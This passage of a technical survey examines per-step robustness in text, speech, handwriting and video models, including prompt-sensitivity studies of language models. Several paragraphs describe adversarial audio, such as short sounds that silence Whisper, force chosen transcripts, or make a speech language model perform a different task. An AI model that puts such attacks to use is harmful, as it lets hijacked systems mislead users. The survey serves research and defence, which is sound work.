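| Fake-News | 88.67% | 87.33% | 87.33% | 71.33% | 78.00% |

For single edits, exhaustive search is the best choice if there is time to run it. Interval arithmetic certified fewer texts and took slightly longer, since it has to run the first layers on every edited text. The Lipschitz certificate is much weaker than the exact result on three of the four datasets, but it takes about a hundredth of a second per AG News article instead of 29 seconds. For two edits, exhaustive search was too slow to finish, and only the Lipschitz method gave any certificate. The Fake-News results come from only 50 articles.

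These results use the $\ell_2$ norm inside the network, but on IMDB the $\ell_\infty$ version certified 31.37% of reviews against one edit and was also more accurate.

The method covers only convolutional networks. Extending it to transformers is difficult because self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its output can change arbitrarily fast as the inputs grow, so no single $G$ holds for all inputs. Most transformers also group characters into tokens, so changing one character can split a word into different tokens. A single typo may then change several steps, and even the number of steps.

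In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) show that a one-layer transformer that reads from left to right is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network. They use this equivalence to adapt a verification method from recurrent networks, which lets them certify robustness to edits that change the length of a text. Inserting or deleting a word shifts the position number of every later word, so their verifier must also track those shifts.

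## Measuring language models that write text

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, so a flip is easy to recognise. A language model might answer a question by writing 200 tokens, each depending on all the earlier ones. The margin can still be measured one token at a time, but a flip at one token might only swap "large" for "big", or might make the rest of a calculation wrong.

Answers also vary between runs, because many systems choose each token at random in proportion to its probability. Companies that sell access to a model often hide its weights and probabilities, so testers see only the text it returns. Current verifiers can't handle models of this size, so the measurements below rely on changing the input and recording the output.

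### Deleting one word and comparing the next token

A leave-one-out test deletes one word and compares the model's predictions with and without it. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, apply it to the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose the model is about to write word $t$. Let $P$ be its probability distribution over the next token, and let $P_{\setminus k}$ be the distribution after deleting the word $k$ places back. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of them with their average, $M$:

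$$D_{t,k} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_w P_{\setminus k}(w) \ln \frac{P_{\setminus k}(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they have no token in common.

Jiang and colleagues call the deleted word a pivot word if deleting it changes the most likely next token, and the token that the model actually wrote is either the old or the new most likely one. In one example, Qwen-3.5-4B had written as far as "While they are not a". The most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%, followed by "significant", at 12.1%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" at 12.1%, which made "significant" the most likely next word. The margin between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin of "complete" over "significant" fell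 from 0.17 to −0.35.

A flip can occur even when the divergence is small. If we treat every word except "complete" as one group, the divergence in this example is only about 0.004. On the same basis, a deletion that lowered a confident prediction from 90% to 60% would give about 0.063, fifteen times as much, without a flip. Both flips and divergence are therefore worth reporting.

The result at each position is a yes or no, not a distance. Deleting a word can make the text ungrammatical, and it moves every later word forward by one place. Either effect could change the prediction even if the word's meaning had no influence. The test is also slow, because a 200-word chain of reasoning has 19,900 pairs of a word and an earlier word to check.

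### Scoring a whole response

To save time, Jiang and colleagues also delete words only from the prompt and measure the effect on the whole response. The model first writes a response $s_1, \dots, s_m$ greedily, always taking the most likely token, which avoids random choices. They then feed the same response back and record the probability of each token, with the full prompt $X$ and with word $k$ missing:

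$$L(X) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_j \ln P(s_j \mid X, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}), \qquad \Delta_k = |L(X_{\setminus k}) - L(X)|$$

They count a word as influential if $\Delta_k$ is at least 0.1. Over a 200-token response, a $\Delta_k$ of 0.1 adds up to 20, which makes the whole response about 485 million times more or less likely. If the change is spread evenly, each token's probability changes by about 10%.

Averaging can hide a large change in one important token. If a deletion makes one token in a 200-token response 22,000 times less likely and doesn't affect the other 199, $\Delta_k$ is only 0.05, even if that token is the final answer. The formula also scores only the original response, so it doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

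### Comparing batches of answers

If the probabilities are hidden, the remaining option is to compare the answers themselves. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), the token-swapping method in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, uses synonyms suggested by GPT-4 as near neighbours. It samples $n$ answers $y_a$ to the original prompt and $m$ answers $y'_b$ to the altered one, with 40 per prompt as the default in its code. It then converts each answer to an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and computes the energy distance between the two batches:

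$$E = \frac{2}{nm} \sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance between two embeddings. (The paper's main text calls it a similarity, which would reverse the sign of $E$, but the code uses a distance.) Suppose the average distance is 0.20 between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered prompt, 0.12 between two answers to the original prompt, and 0.14 between two answers to the altered prompt. Then $E$ is $0.40 - 0.12 - 0.14 = 0.14$.

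The distances among answers to the original prompt form the null distribution, which shows how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. To test whether $E$ is larger than chance would produce, the program pools all the answers, then 500 times splits them at random into two batches and recalculates $E$. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $E$ at least as large as the real one. In one example, a hospital note about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, though someone who saw only the ranking might have thought they mattered.

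The scores are not radii. The formal definition divides the effect by the size of the swap, but the published algorithm omits this division, so a word whose closest synonym is far away can look more sensitive than it is. The program also averages the p-values for a word's synonyms. If three synonyms give 0.01, 0.60 and 0.80, the average is 0.47, which hides the synonym that changed the answers. In a 50-token prompt, two or three tokens would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Testing three synonyms for each token in that prompt would require 6,000 answers, plus those for the original prompt.

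Different models ranked the same words very differently. Rank correlations between pairs of the seven models ran from −0.07 to 0.44, where 1 means an identical order, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. The paper attributes this to differences between the models, but random variation in the answers would also lower the correlations. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated when there were few samples and stabilized as the number grew. Running the analysis twice on the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

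### Asking models about their own pivot words

Jiang and colleagues looked for pivot words in the reasoning of four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). For each pivot word, they showed the same model its reasoning so far, with the pivot word marked, and the next word it had written. They asked whether deleting the marked word would change that next word. The deletion had already changed the model's prediction, so the right answer was always yes.

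The models often answered no. Across models and benchmarks, the share of no answers ranged from 31.3% to 79.7% for the Qwen models and from 10.7% to 46.4% for the Gemma models. In the earlier example, Qwen-3.5-4B answered no about "and".

They also asked the models whether a whole response depended on an influential word in the prompt. The share of "no" answers ranged from 9.1% to 68.0%. But the instructions for this question described common words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler, which encourages a "no". The word-level question contained no such hint, so its results are better evidence.

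Jiang and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't shrink as models get larger. At the word level, the larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one on any benchmark, and the larger Gemma model did worse on two of the three. At the response level, however, the larger model had the lower rate in five of six comparisons, though one of those five used only eight words from the larger model.

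Three of the paper's authors rated 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had wrongly judged to have no effect. They considered 87% superfluous to the reasoning (84% on GSM8K, 90% on TruthfulQA and 86% on MMLU). Each author rated a different set of 50, so their agreement can't be measured.

In a separate test on GSM8K, human raters, GPT-5.6 and a Gemini model answered the same question as the models being tested. Their agreement with the models' answers was moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for the models' judgements. But the right answer was always yes, so whenever the judges and the models agreed on no, they were all wrong. It may be that hardly anyone would guess that an "and" 17 words back could matter, in which case the models are not unusually bad at predicting their own behaviour.

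### Suppressing one word

Jiang and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy by suppressing one such word. They ranked the prompt words by $\Delta_k$ and asked the model whether each was important, in turn, stopping at the first it labelled unimportant. They set that word's key and value vectors to zero in every layer, so that it kept its position but contributed nothing directly to the attention output. The model then generated a new response. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after. The average also includes GSM-Symbolic and AQUA-RAT, two more sets of maths problems.

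| | GSM8K | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 72.3 → 81.2 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.9 → 81.0 | 76.2 → 77.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.5 → 87.8 | 69.9 → 71.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.6 → 93.4 | 78.5 → 79.6 |

These figures come from one greedy response per question. When the models instead sampled tokens, over five runs on a smaller set of questions, the largest gain shrank from 8.9 points to 5.5. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the gain on TruthfulQA disappeared and accuracy on MMLU fell by a point.

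Accuracy depends heavily on which word is suppressed. For Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, suppressing the most influential word without first asking the model whether it was important cut accuracy from 72.3% to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. Suppressing a random lower-ranked word that the model labeled unimportant raised accuracy to 75.6%. So about a third of the 8.9-point gain seems to come from suppressing almost any unimportant word.

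Some of the gain may also have come from longer reasoning. The suppressed words included many from the instructions, such as "sentences", "final", "concise" and "short". Suppressing one of these could weaken an instruction to be brief, and a model that reasons for longer may get more answers right. Jiang and colleagues report timings for only five questions per model. On those, the second response took about as long to write as the first, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

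### Were the words nearly tied?

In the flip from "complete" to "significant", the top two words were at 14.4% and 12.1%, so almost any disturbance could have reversed their order. Jiang and colleagues don't report the margins at their pivot words, so near-ties like this one could explain many of the word-level flips.

They can't explain the response-level results, which don't depend on which token is most likely. When "complete" fell from 14.4% to 8.5%, its log-probability fell by 0.53. In a 200-token response, one change of that size adds less than 0.003 to $\Delta_k$, so it would take 38 of them to reach the threshold of 0.1. A word that passes the threshold must therefore affect many tokens in the response, or a few tokens very strongly.

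The table shows whether models also misjudge the words with the strongest influence. It lists how often they judged an influential prompt word to be unimportant as the threshold rises, with the number of words in brackets. It covers the five cases that still have more than 50 words at a threshold of 0.2.

| | $\Delta_k \ge 0.1$ | $\Delta_k \ge 0.2$ | $\Delta_k \ge 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 30.0% (293) | 26.7% (120) | 17.9% (39) |
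| Qwen-3.5-4B, TruthfulQA | 68.0% (269) | 48.7% (115) | 40.0% (55) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 38.5% (174) | 43.0% (93) | 43.5% (69) |
| Gemma-3-12B, TruthfulQA | 26.5% (226) | 8.0% (75) | 6.5% (31) |
| Gemma-3-27B, TruthfulQA | 19.8% (308) | 9.5% (137) | 1.4% (73) |

The objection is partly right about the Gemma models, which rarely misjudged the most influential words and made most of their mistakes on weak effects. But the Qwen models misjudged 18% to 44% of the words in the last column.

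The effect on final answers is mixed too. Among the GSM8K questions on which Qwen-3.5-4B had a word suppressed, the reasoning changed in substance on 29.4% and the final answer changed on 23.0%. The answer went from wrong to right on 13.5% of these questions and from right to wrong on 4.6%. These changes can't all be attributed to one broken tie, because the word stays suppressed throughout the second response.

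### Other one-word changes

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word, such as "banana" or "giraffe", to the end of a question. They tested seven models on 900 questions and allowed only one token for the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

| Added word | GPT-5-nano | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
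| None | 64.7 | 59.1 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Polite | 63.3 | 59.9 | 19.9 | 32.3 |
| Random | 60.3 | 45.9 | 15.7 | 30.4 |
| Strongly abusive | 62.0 | 46.9 | 15.6 | 30.8 |

Random words lowered accuracy more than strongly abusive ones in six of the seven models, although Shimgekar and colleagues emphasise the harm done by abusive language. Perhaps a random word such as "giraffe" is harder to separate from the question than "please" or an insult, because it could be part of the question.

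When the models could answer at length, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. This fits the near-tie explanation, because a model that has to guess the result of a calculation in one token may give several answers similar probabilities. The figures are also net changes, so opposite changes may have cancelled out.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, replaced one token in the instructions around a question with a synonym, such as "useful" for "helpful", and measured how far the model's internal state moved. Swaps in the second half of the instructions had more effect in the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, while swaps in the first half had more effect in the largest Qwen1.5 model, with 4 billion parameters. The older GPT-2 and Pythia families showed no such pattern. Because the study measured distances inside the network, it doesn't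 show which swaps would have changed an answer.

### Changes to many tokens

Other recent work on prompt sensitivity changes many tokens at once, so it doesn't measure per-step robustness. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) rewrote entire benchmarks with typos, split words, extra symbols and paraphrases. It reports that "a single perturbation", meaning one type of change applied to every question, not one changed word, changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The drops for six open models were between 7.1% and 9.4%.

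Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, the total variance is

$$\text{Var}_i(p_i) + \text{average}_i\big[\,p_i(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The second reflects questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others, and it made up as much as half of the total for some models.

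Each version ran only once, so any randomness between runs counts as sensitivity to wording. For example, a model that ignores wording but has a 90% chance of getting any question right on any run would have every $p_i$ at about 0.9 over many versions. The first term would be close to zero and the second about 0.09, so the model would seem sensitive only to wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the second term as an upper bound on sensitivity to wording. Running the unchanged prompt several times would show how much of that term is chance, which is the purpose of the null distribution in DBSA.

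In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed between 5% and 50% of a text, comparing random replacements with ones chosen from a gradient-based shortlist at the same positions. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well, rose from 3.92 to 4.81 for the random replacements and to 5.38 for the chosen ones. The chosen replacements also did more damage than the random ones in all five other models tested.

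Measures of damage don't always agree. Replacing a random 30% of tokens changed GPT-2's generated text by almost the same amount as replacing a random 30% of words. But the negative log-likelihood was 8.57 for tokens and 7.38 for words, so a model can look equally robust to two changes by one measure and not by the other.

An unchanged answer can also hide internal changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues split a model's output score into contributions from combinations of words, called interactions. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are visible and the rest are masked, the basic interaction for that combination is

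$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S')$$

The interaction between two words is the score with both visible, minus the two scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither. The effect of masking one word in the full text, called its leave-one-out score, equals the sum of all the interactions that include it. This score can therefore stay the same when the interactions change, if the changes cancel out.

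Qin and colleagues made small changes to the formatting of the instructions, such as the capitalization and separators. In their example cases where the answer stayed the same, between 60% and 80% of the important interactions still reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across 50 open models, interactions were generally more stable in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. Interactions among many words were the least stable, but this may partly be due to the formula, which combines 1,024 scores for an interaction of ten words, so small changes in each can add up.

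### How a change spreads through the layers

Most of the evidence on how changes spread also comes from edits that can affect several tokens. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names in maths problems or rewrote numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of 677 problems.

Han and colleagues converted each layer's internal state into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and measured how far these probabilities diverged between the original and rewritten problems. In Mistral-7B, the divergence at layer 4 was about 1.7 times as large for problems whose answer flipped as for those whose answer held, and by the final layer it was 9.9 times as large. Some of that growth is expected because the flipped problems were selected for ending in different answers,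 so the early layers are more informative. The two versions of a flipped problem first disagreed on the most likely token at layer 9.1 on average, compared with layer 11.6 for the others. But such signals only weakly predicted which answers would flip. The best scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They also tried to restore the right answer by copying the internal state from the original version into one layer, at the positions where the two versions differed. This worked for 43 of 60 flipped problems in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. In some models, the effect of the change may spread too widely to be undone at a single layer.

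Liu and Chu measured the distance between internal states for different wordings of the full instructions. In Llama3.2-3B, it grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier draws similar inputs together. But they scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 and evidently didn't scale the language models' vectors, since two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Internal vectors in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance even if the angle between the vectors stayed the same.

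In another test, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's internal state with the other's, which made the output probabilities more alike. For Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The larger effect in later layers is expected, because fewer layers remain in which the two states can diverge again.

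*TokDrift* (2025) rewrites computer code so that the model splits it into different tokens, and compares only the directions of the model's state vectors before and after the rewrite. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the vectors were most alike in the middle layers and less alike again at the output. A small difference in the middle of a network therefore doesn't guarantee a small difference in what it writes.

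## Measuring speech, pen strokes and video frames

Speech, handwriting and video reach a model as numbers that can change by any amount, rather than as words from a fixed vocabulary, so the per-step radius applies to them directly. For sound, however, it isn't obvious what counts as one step. A recording consists of thousands of samples (air-pressure readings) per second, and most speech models first convert them into a much shorter series of frames. Changing one frame differs from changing one stretch of sound, and a radius for one doesn't convert into a radius for the other.

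### From sound to frames

Ryou and colleagues describe the usual conversion:

1. Cut the recording into short slices, which often overlap.
2. Subtract 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones, and fade out the edges of the slice.
3. Compute the strength of each frequency in the slice with a Fourier transform, and square it.
4. Add up the squares within a small number of frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing. These bands are called a Mel filter bank.
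5. Take the logarithm of each band's total.

Each slice becomes one frame, a vector with one number per band. For spoken digits recorded at 8,000 samples per second, Ryou and colleagues used slices of 256 samples that start 200 samples apart. Neighbouring slices share 56 samples, and a change to any of these alters two frames. Only the middle 144 samples of a slice, or 18 milliseconds, belong to that slice alone.

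Many models use more overlap. The model in *Bigger is not Always Better* (2023) learns its own conversion from sound to frames, computing each frame from about 30 milliseconds of sound and starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. Every sample feeds into two or three frames, so any change to the sound affects more than one frame.

Conversely, a change to one frame may not correspond to any sound. Neighbouring frames describe some of the same samples, so altering one frame alone can produce a series that no recording would give. Quite different waveforms can also have the same spectrum, because squaring discards the timing of each frequency within the slice. The Fourier transform itself is reversible, although *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) attributes the loss to it. To hear a change made to frames, researchers have to rebuild the sound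 with a program called a vocoder. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the rebuilt speech sounded better when a constraint steered the changes towards ones the vocoder could reproduce.

The logarithm also makes sizes harder to compare. Adding 0.1 to a band's logarithm raises its energy by about 10%, which is a much smaller amount of sound in a pause than in a loud vowel. The same radius in features can therefore correspond to very different radii in sound within one recording.

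### What counts as a failure

For a classifier of spoken commands such as "stop" and "go", a flip is a change in the predicted class, as it is for a text classifier. A flip is harder to define for a system that transcribes speech, because a transcript can contain any words, in any number, and some mistakes hardly matter. Ko and colleagues restricted POPQORN to classifiers because defining a mistake in other tasks isn't straightforward.

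The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the transcript reads "turn the light off", the rate is 25%. It is also 25% for "turn the lights on", which means the opposite. Extra words can make the rate exceed 100%.

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) turns a transcript into a yes-or-no result. The method fixes a threshold and a reference sentence, which need not be what the speaker said, and counts a failure when the transcript's distance from the reference reaches the threshold.

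This definition allows a certificate based on voting, as with the altered copies of a text. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the recording many times, and let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that pass. If $p$ is more than half, the majority verdict stays the same for every change to the recording with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right)$$

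where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If 90% of the copies pass, $R$ is $1.28\sigma$. $R$ also holds for a change to any one stretch of the recording but, like the masking certificates for text, it doesn't show which stretch is weakest.

### Certifying spoken commands

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, was the first to certify speech classifiers based on recurrent networks. It lets every sample of the input audio change by up to the same amount, so its speech results are lower bounds on the whole-input radius, and none of them is for a single frame.

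Ryou and colleagues rearrange the conversion into frames as a matrix multiplication, a squaring, another matrix multiplication and a logarithm, so that they can carry the bounds through it. The matrix multiplications lose no precision. For the squaring and the logarithm, Prover encloses each curve between two lines, as it does inside the network.

The lower bound on the squaring step must stay positive because the next step takes a logarithm. Suppose a value lies between 1 and 4, so its square lies between 1 and 16. The upper bound is the line joining the two ends of the curve. The lower bound would normally be the tangent at the midpoint, 2.5, but that line falls to −1.25 at the left end. Prover instead uses the tangent at a point just below 2, which stays just above zero.

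Ryou and colleagues measured the size of a change in decibels relative to the loudest sample, so a change of −80 dB is one ten-thousandth the size of that sample. On spoken digits, with one plane per LSTM product, Prover certified 86% of recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. When they replaced the lines for the squaring and the logarithm with plain intervals, the figures fell to 61% and 20%.

A second classifier distinguished 35 spoken words, so certifying a recording required proving that the right word scored higher than each of the other 34. By combining several planes, Prover certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Each test used the first 100 recordings that its network classified correctly. The networks were only 83.6% accurate on digits and 80% on words.

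All of these changes are extremely quiet. Standard 16-bit audio stores each sample in steps of about 1/33,000 of the maximum. In a recording at full volume, a change at −90 dB is about one step, −100 dB is a third of a step and −110 dB is a tenth. The certificates for the 35-word classifier therefore cover changes smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary audio file, and far smaller than background noise.

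Prover could presumably certify larger changes to one stretch of samples if all the others stayed fixed, but Ryou and colleagues published one-step bounds only for images of handwritten digits cut into seven slices. Prover's bounds were larger than POPQORN's at every slice. For the first slice, which takes the longest, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with mixed ones, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. POPQORN was too slow for the speech classifiers.

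### One time step or all of them

Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, compared changes at one time step with changes at all time steps, but they changed the features rather than the sound. One of their networks classifies three kinds of computer-generated noise using two features per step. The other two, an LSTM and an LSTM with convolutional layers, take recordings of nine men pronouncing two Japanese vowels, with 12 features per step and 7 to 29 steps. The nine classes are evidently the nine speakers, although Pal and Johnson call them vowels.

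The table gives the percentage of recordings reported as robust when every feature may change, either at one step or at all steps. The sizes of the changes are percentages of the mean feature value.

| Size of change | Noise: one step | Noise: all steps | Speech, LSTM: one step | Speech, LSTM: all steps | Speech, convolutional: one step | Speech, convolutional: all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
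| 50% | 98.0 | 80.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 97.4 | 65.9 |
| 70% | 94.0 | 25.7 | 100 | 27.2 | 97.1 | 18.8 |
| 90% | 63.3 | 8.3 | 100 | 8.4 | 97.1 | 0 |

It is plausible that one step matters so little here. A speaker's voice is present in every step of a recording, so changing one step leaves plenty of evidence.

The figures are hard to trust. At a size of 50%, the LSTM for speech is reported as robust on 74.9% of recordings when all 12 features may change at every step, but on 68.2% when only one feature may. Any change to one feature is also allowed when all 12 may change, so the first figure can't be higher unless the sizes mean different things in the two tests.

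Another problem is that the published formula for the products in LSTM gates multiplies the centres of two sets but doesn't scale their spreads. If two factors each lie between 1 and 3, each has a centre of 2 and a spread of 1. On the most natural reading, the formula puts their product between 2 and 6, but the product can be anything from 1 to 9. These percentages are therefore not certificates unless Pal and Johnson's program calculates the products differently. Pal and Johnson also don't say which time step they changed or report how robustness varies by position.

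### Short stretches of speech

There is still little per-frame evidence for speech recognisers that write transcripts. There appears to be no published per-frame radius for a transcript, from either a search or a proof. The work from 2025 and 2026 measures related things.

Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured how strongly each input frame influences the vectors that speech transformers compute at each moment. They point out that removing a single frame isn't very meaningful, since a lot can be inferred from the frames around it, so they used gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. Most of the influence on a vector came from the frame at the same moment, and the influence of earlier and later frames fell off quickly with distance. Networks trained to identify words used a wider range of frames than those trained to identify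 individual speech sounds, and networks that track pitch used the narrowest.

So a very small change to one frame probably affects little beyond the nearby words. But a frame's influence on an internal vector doesn't show how close the output is to flipping. Measuring that would require the gradient of the margin, which CLEVER-RNN uses to estimate a radius.

Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, tested whether the timing of a sound in a recording matters. They added the same non-speech sounds, such as church bells and a hand saw, either during speech or during pauses. With the added sound at a tenth of the speech's amplitude (20 dB quieter), the word error rate rose by 5.6 points when the sound was added during speech and by 0.5 points when it was added during pauses. The pauses seem to have been about half as long as the speech, so they contained less added sound, but that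 alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

The encoders' internal vectors usually changed more when the sound was in the pauses, even though the transcripts degraded less. How far a vector moves is therefore a poor substitute for checking the transcript. The larger change fits the logarithm's effect on quiet slices, although several of the encoders read the waveform directly and learn their own features. The added sound also affected speech frames that did not contain it. This effect weakened with distance and levelled off above zero after about 200 milliseconds.

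These sounds filled many frames at once. An older test in *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) also changed many frames at once by deleting chunks of audio, 100 chunks at a time in one version.

Other studies add a short, specially made sound before the speech without changing the speech itself. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), one such sound made OpenAI's Whisper recogniser return an empty transcript for almost any speech that followed. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports that a short, very quiet sound could change which task a speech language model performed, so that a model asked for a French translation wrote an English transcript.

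In the broadest test so far, *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) tried sounds of about one second on 13 recognisers from four families. In an average of 97.6% of attempts, the transcript began with a phrase the researchers had chosen, usually followed by a correct transcript of the real speech. On the eight recognisers that write transcripts one token at a time, a second set of sounds replaced the entire transcript with a chosen sentence more than 90% of the time. A third set, designed only to cause errors, raised the average word error rate on those eight to about 120%.

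These results limit what Meng and colleagues' finding can support. Tiny changes to ordinary speech may have only local effects, but a sound designed for the purpose can affect every word after it. Still, a second of audio contains about 50 frames of 20 milliseconds each, and adding sound before a recording doesn't change any existing frame. AdvPulse, a 2020 method that Liu and colleagues describe, is closer to a change of that kind because it overlays a sound lasting less than a second on the speech at an arbitrary moment. It targeted a speaker classifier and a classifier for ten commands, not systems that produce transcripts.

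### Pen strokes

Ko and colleagues name speech recognition as an application of POPQORN, but their main experiments contain no audio. Their closest example to a continuous signal is handwriting. They trained LSTMs on digits recorded as sequences of pen displacements, each measured from the previous point. They certified an $\ell_2$ bound for each step with the others fixed, and called the steps with the smallest bounds "sensitive strokes".

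In a drawing of the digit 1, the starting point had a relatively large bound, and points late in the sequence generally had larger bounds than earlier ones. In a two-stroke drawing of a 4, the bounds were small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second.

Geometry can account for all of this. If $d_i$ is the displacement at step $i$, the pen's position at step $t$ is

$$p_t = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_t$$

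A change to $d_s$ therefore moves point $s$ and every later point by the same amount. Changing the first displacement moves the whole drawing without altering its shape, while changing the last moves a single point. A change in between shifts the later part of the drawing relative to the earlier part, which does the most damage where the pen jumps to a new stroke. For example, a 4 is recognisable largely by the position of its second stroke relative to its first.

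Ko and colleagues likewise say the bounds are larger for late steps because a late change can move fewer points, though looser proofs for early steps could produce some of this trend. They published pictures for only two digits and no averages by position, so it isn't clear how general the pattern is.

### One frame of video

The evidence for single frames is much stronger in video. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, tested three networks that read 32 frames at a time on 4,000 clips of human actions, such as arranging flowers. They altered only one of the 32 frames, trying each position in turn. They found each alteration with a gradient-based search that could change each pixel value by up to a set amount on a scale from 0 to 255.

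Two of the networks were vulnerable at every fourth frame, I3D from frame 3 to frame 31 and SlowFast from frame 1 to frame 29. The third network, ir-CSN, was vulnerable at every frame. The table shows the percentage of clips whose label changed when the search altered each network's most vulnerable frame.

| Largest change per pixel | I3D, frame 31 | SlowFast, frame 29 | ir-CSN, frame 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
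| 2 | 83 | 73 | 60 |
| 4 | 95 | 90 | 79 |
| 8 | 99 | 96 | 91 |
| 16 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

In the terms used for text, the first row means that for 83% of clips, I3D's per-step radius at frame 31 is at most 2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Such small changes work partly because a video frame contains tens of thousands of pixels, and their effects can add up.

Hwang and colleagues trace the regular pattern to how the networks handle time. Each window in I3D's first layer covers five frames and starts two frames after the previous one. The next layer keeps only every second result, so the remaining windows start four frames apart. The average sizes of the first layer's weights for the five frames are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame in each window gets about 59% of the total. If the first window begins two frames before the clip, as is usual with padding, the last frames of the remaining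 windows are 3, 7, 11 and so on, which are the weak frames.

SlowFast has two branches, one that reads all 32 frames and one that reads every fourth. Its weak frames are the eight that both branches read. The ir-CSN model has no such pattern because its first layers don't skip any frames. Its vulnerability rises somewhat at the two ends of the clip, probably because of the blank padding there. Even at its strongest position, changes of up to 16 per pixel altered the label of 75.4% of clips.

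Random noise of up to 64 per pixel caused errors in the networks less often but revealed the same weakest frames, and 100 clips were enough to find them. This supports the structural explanation, since random noise is not tailored to any network or clip.

People rarely noticed the altered frame, which is on screen for 33 to 40 milliseconds. Fifteen viewers compared original and altered clips and reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical clips. When they saw the altered frame as a still image, they often spotted the stronger changes.

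Sampling can also make a frame look perfectly robust. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video of 3,600. The other 3,584 frames never reach the model, so changing any one of them cannot affect its answer, and their per-step radius is infinite. A profile of such a video should mark these frames as unread, because a viewer might see something important in them that the model misses.

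## Checking that a fragile position is real

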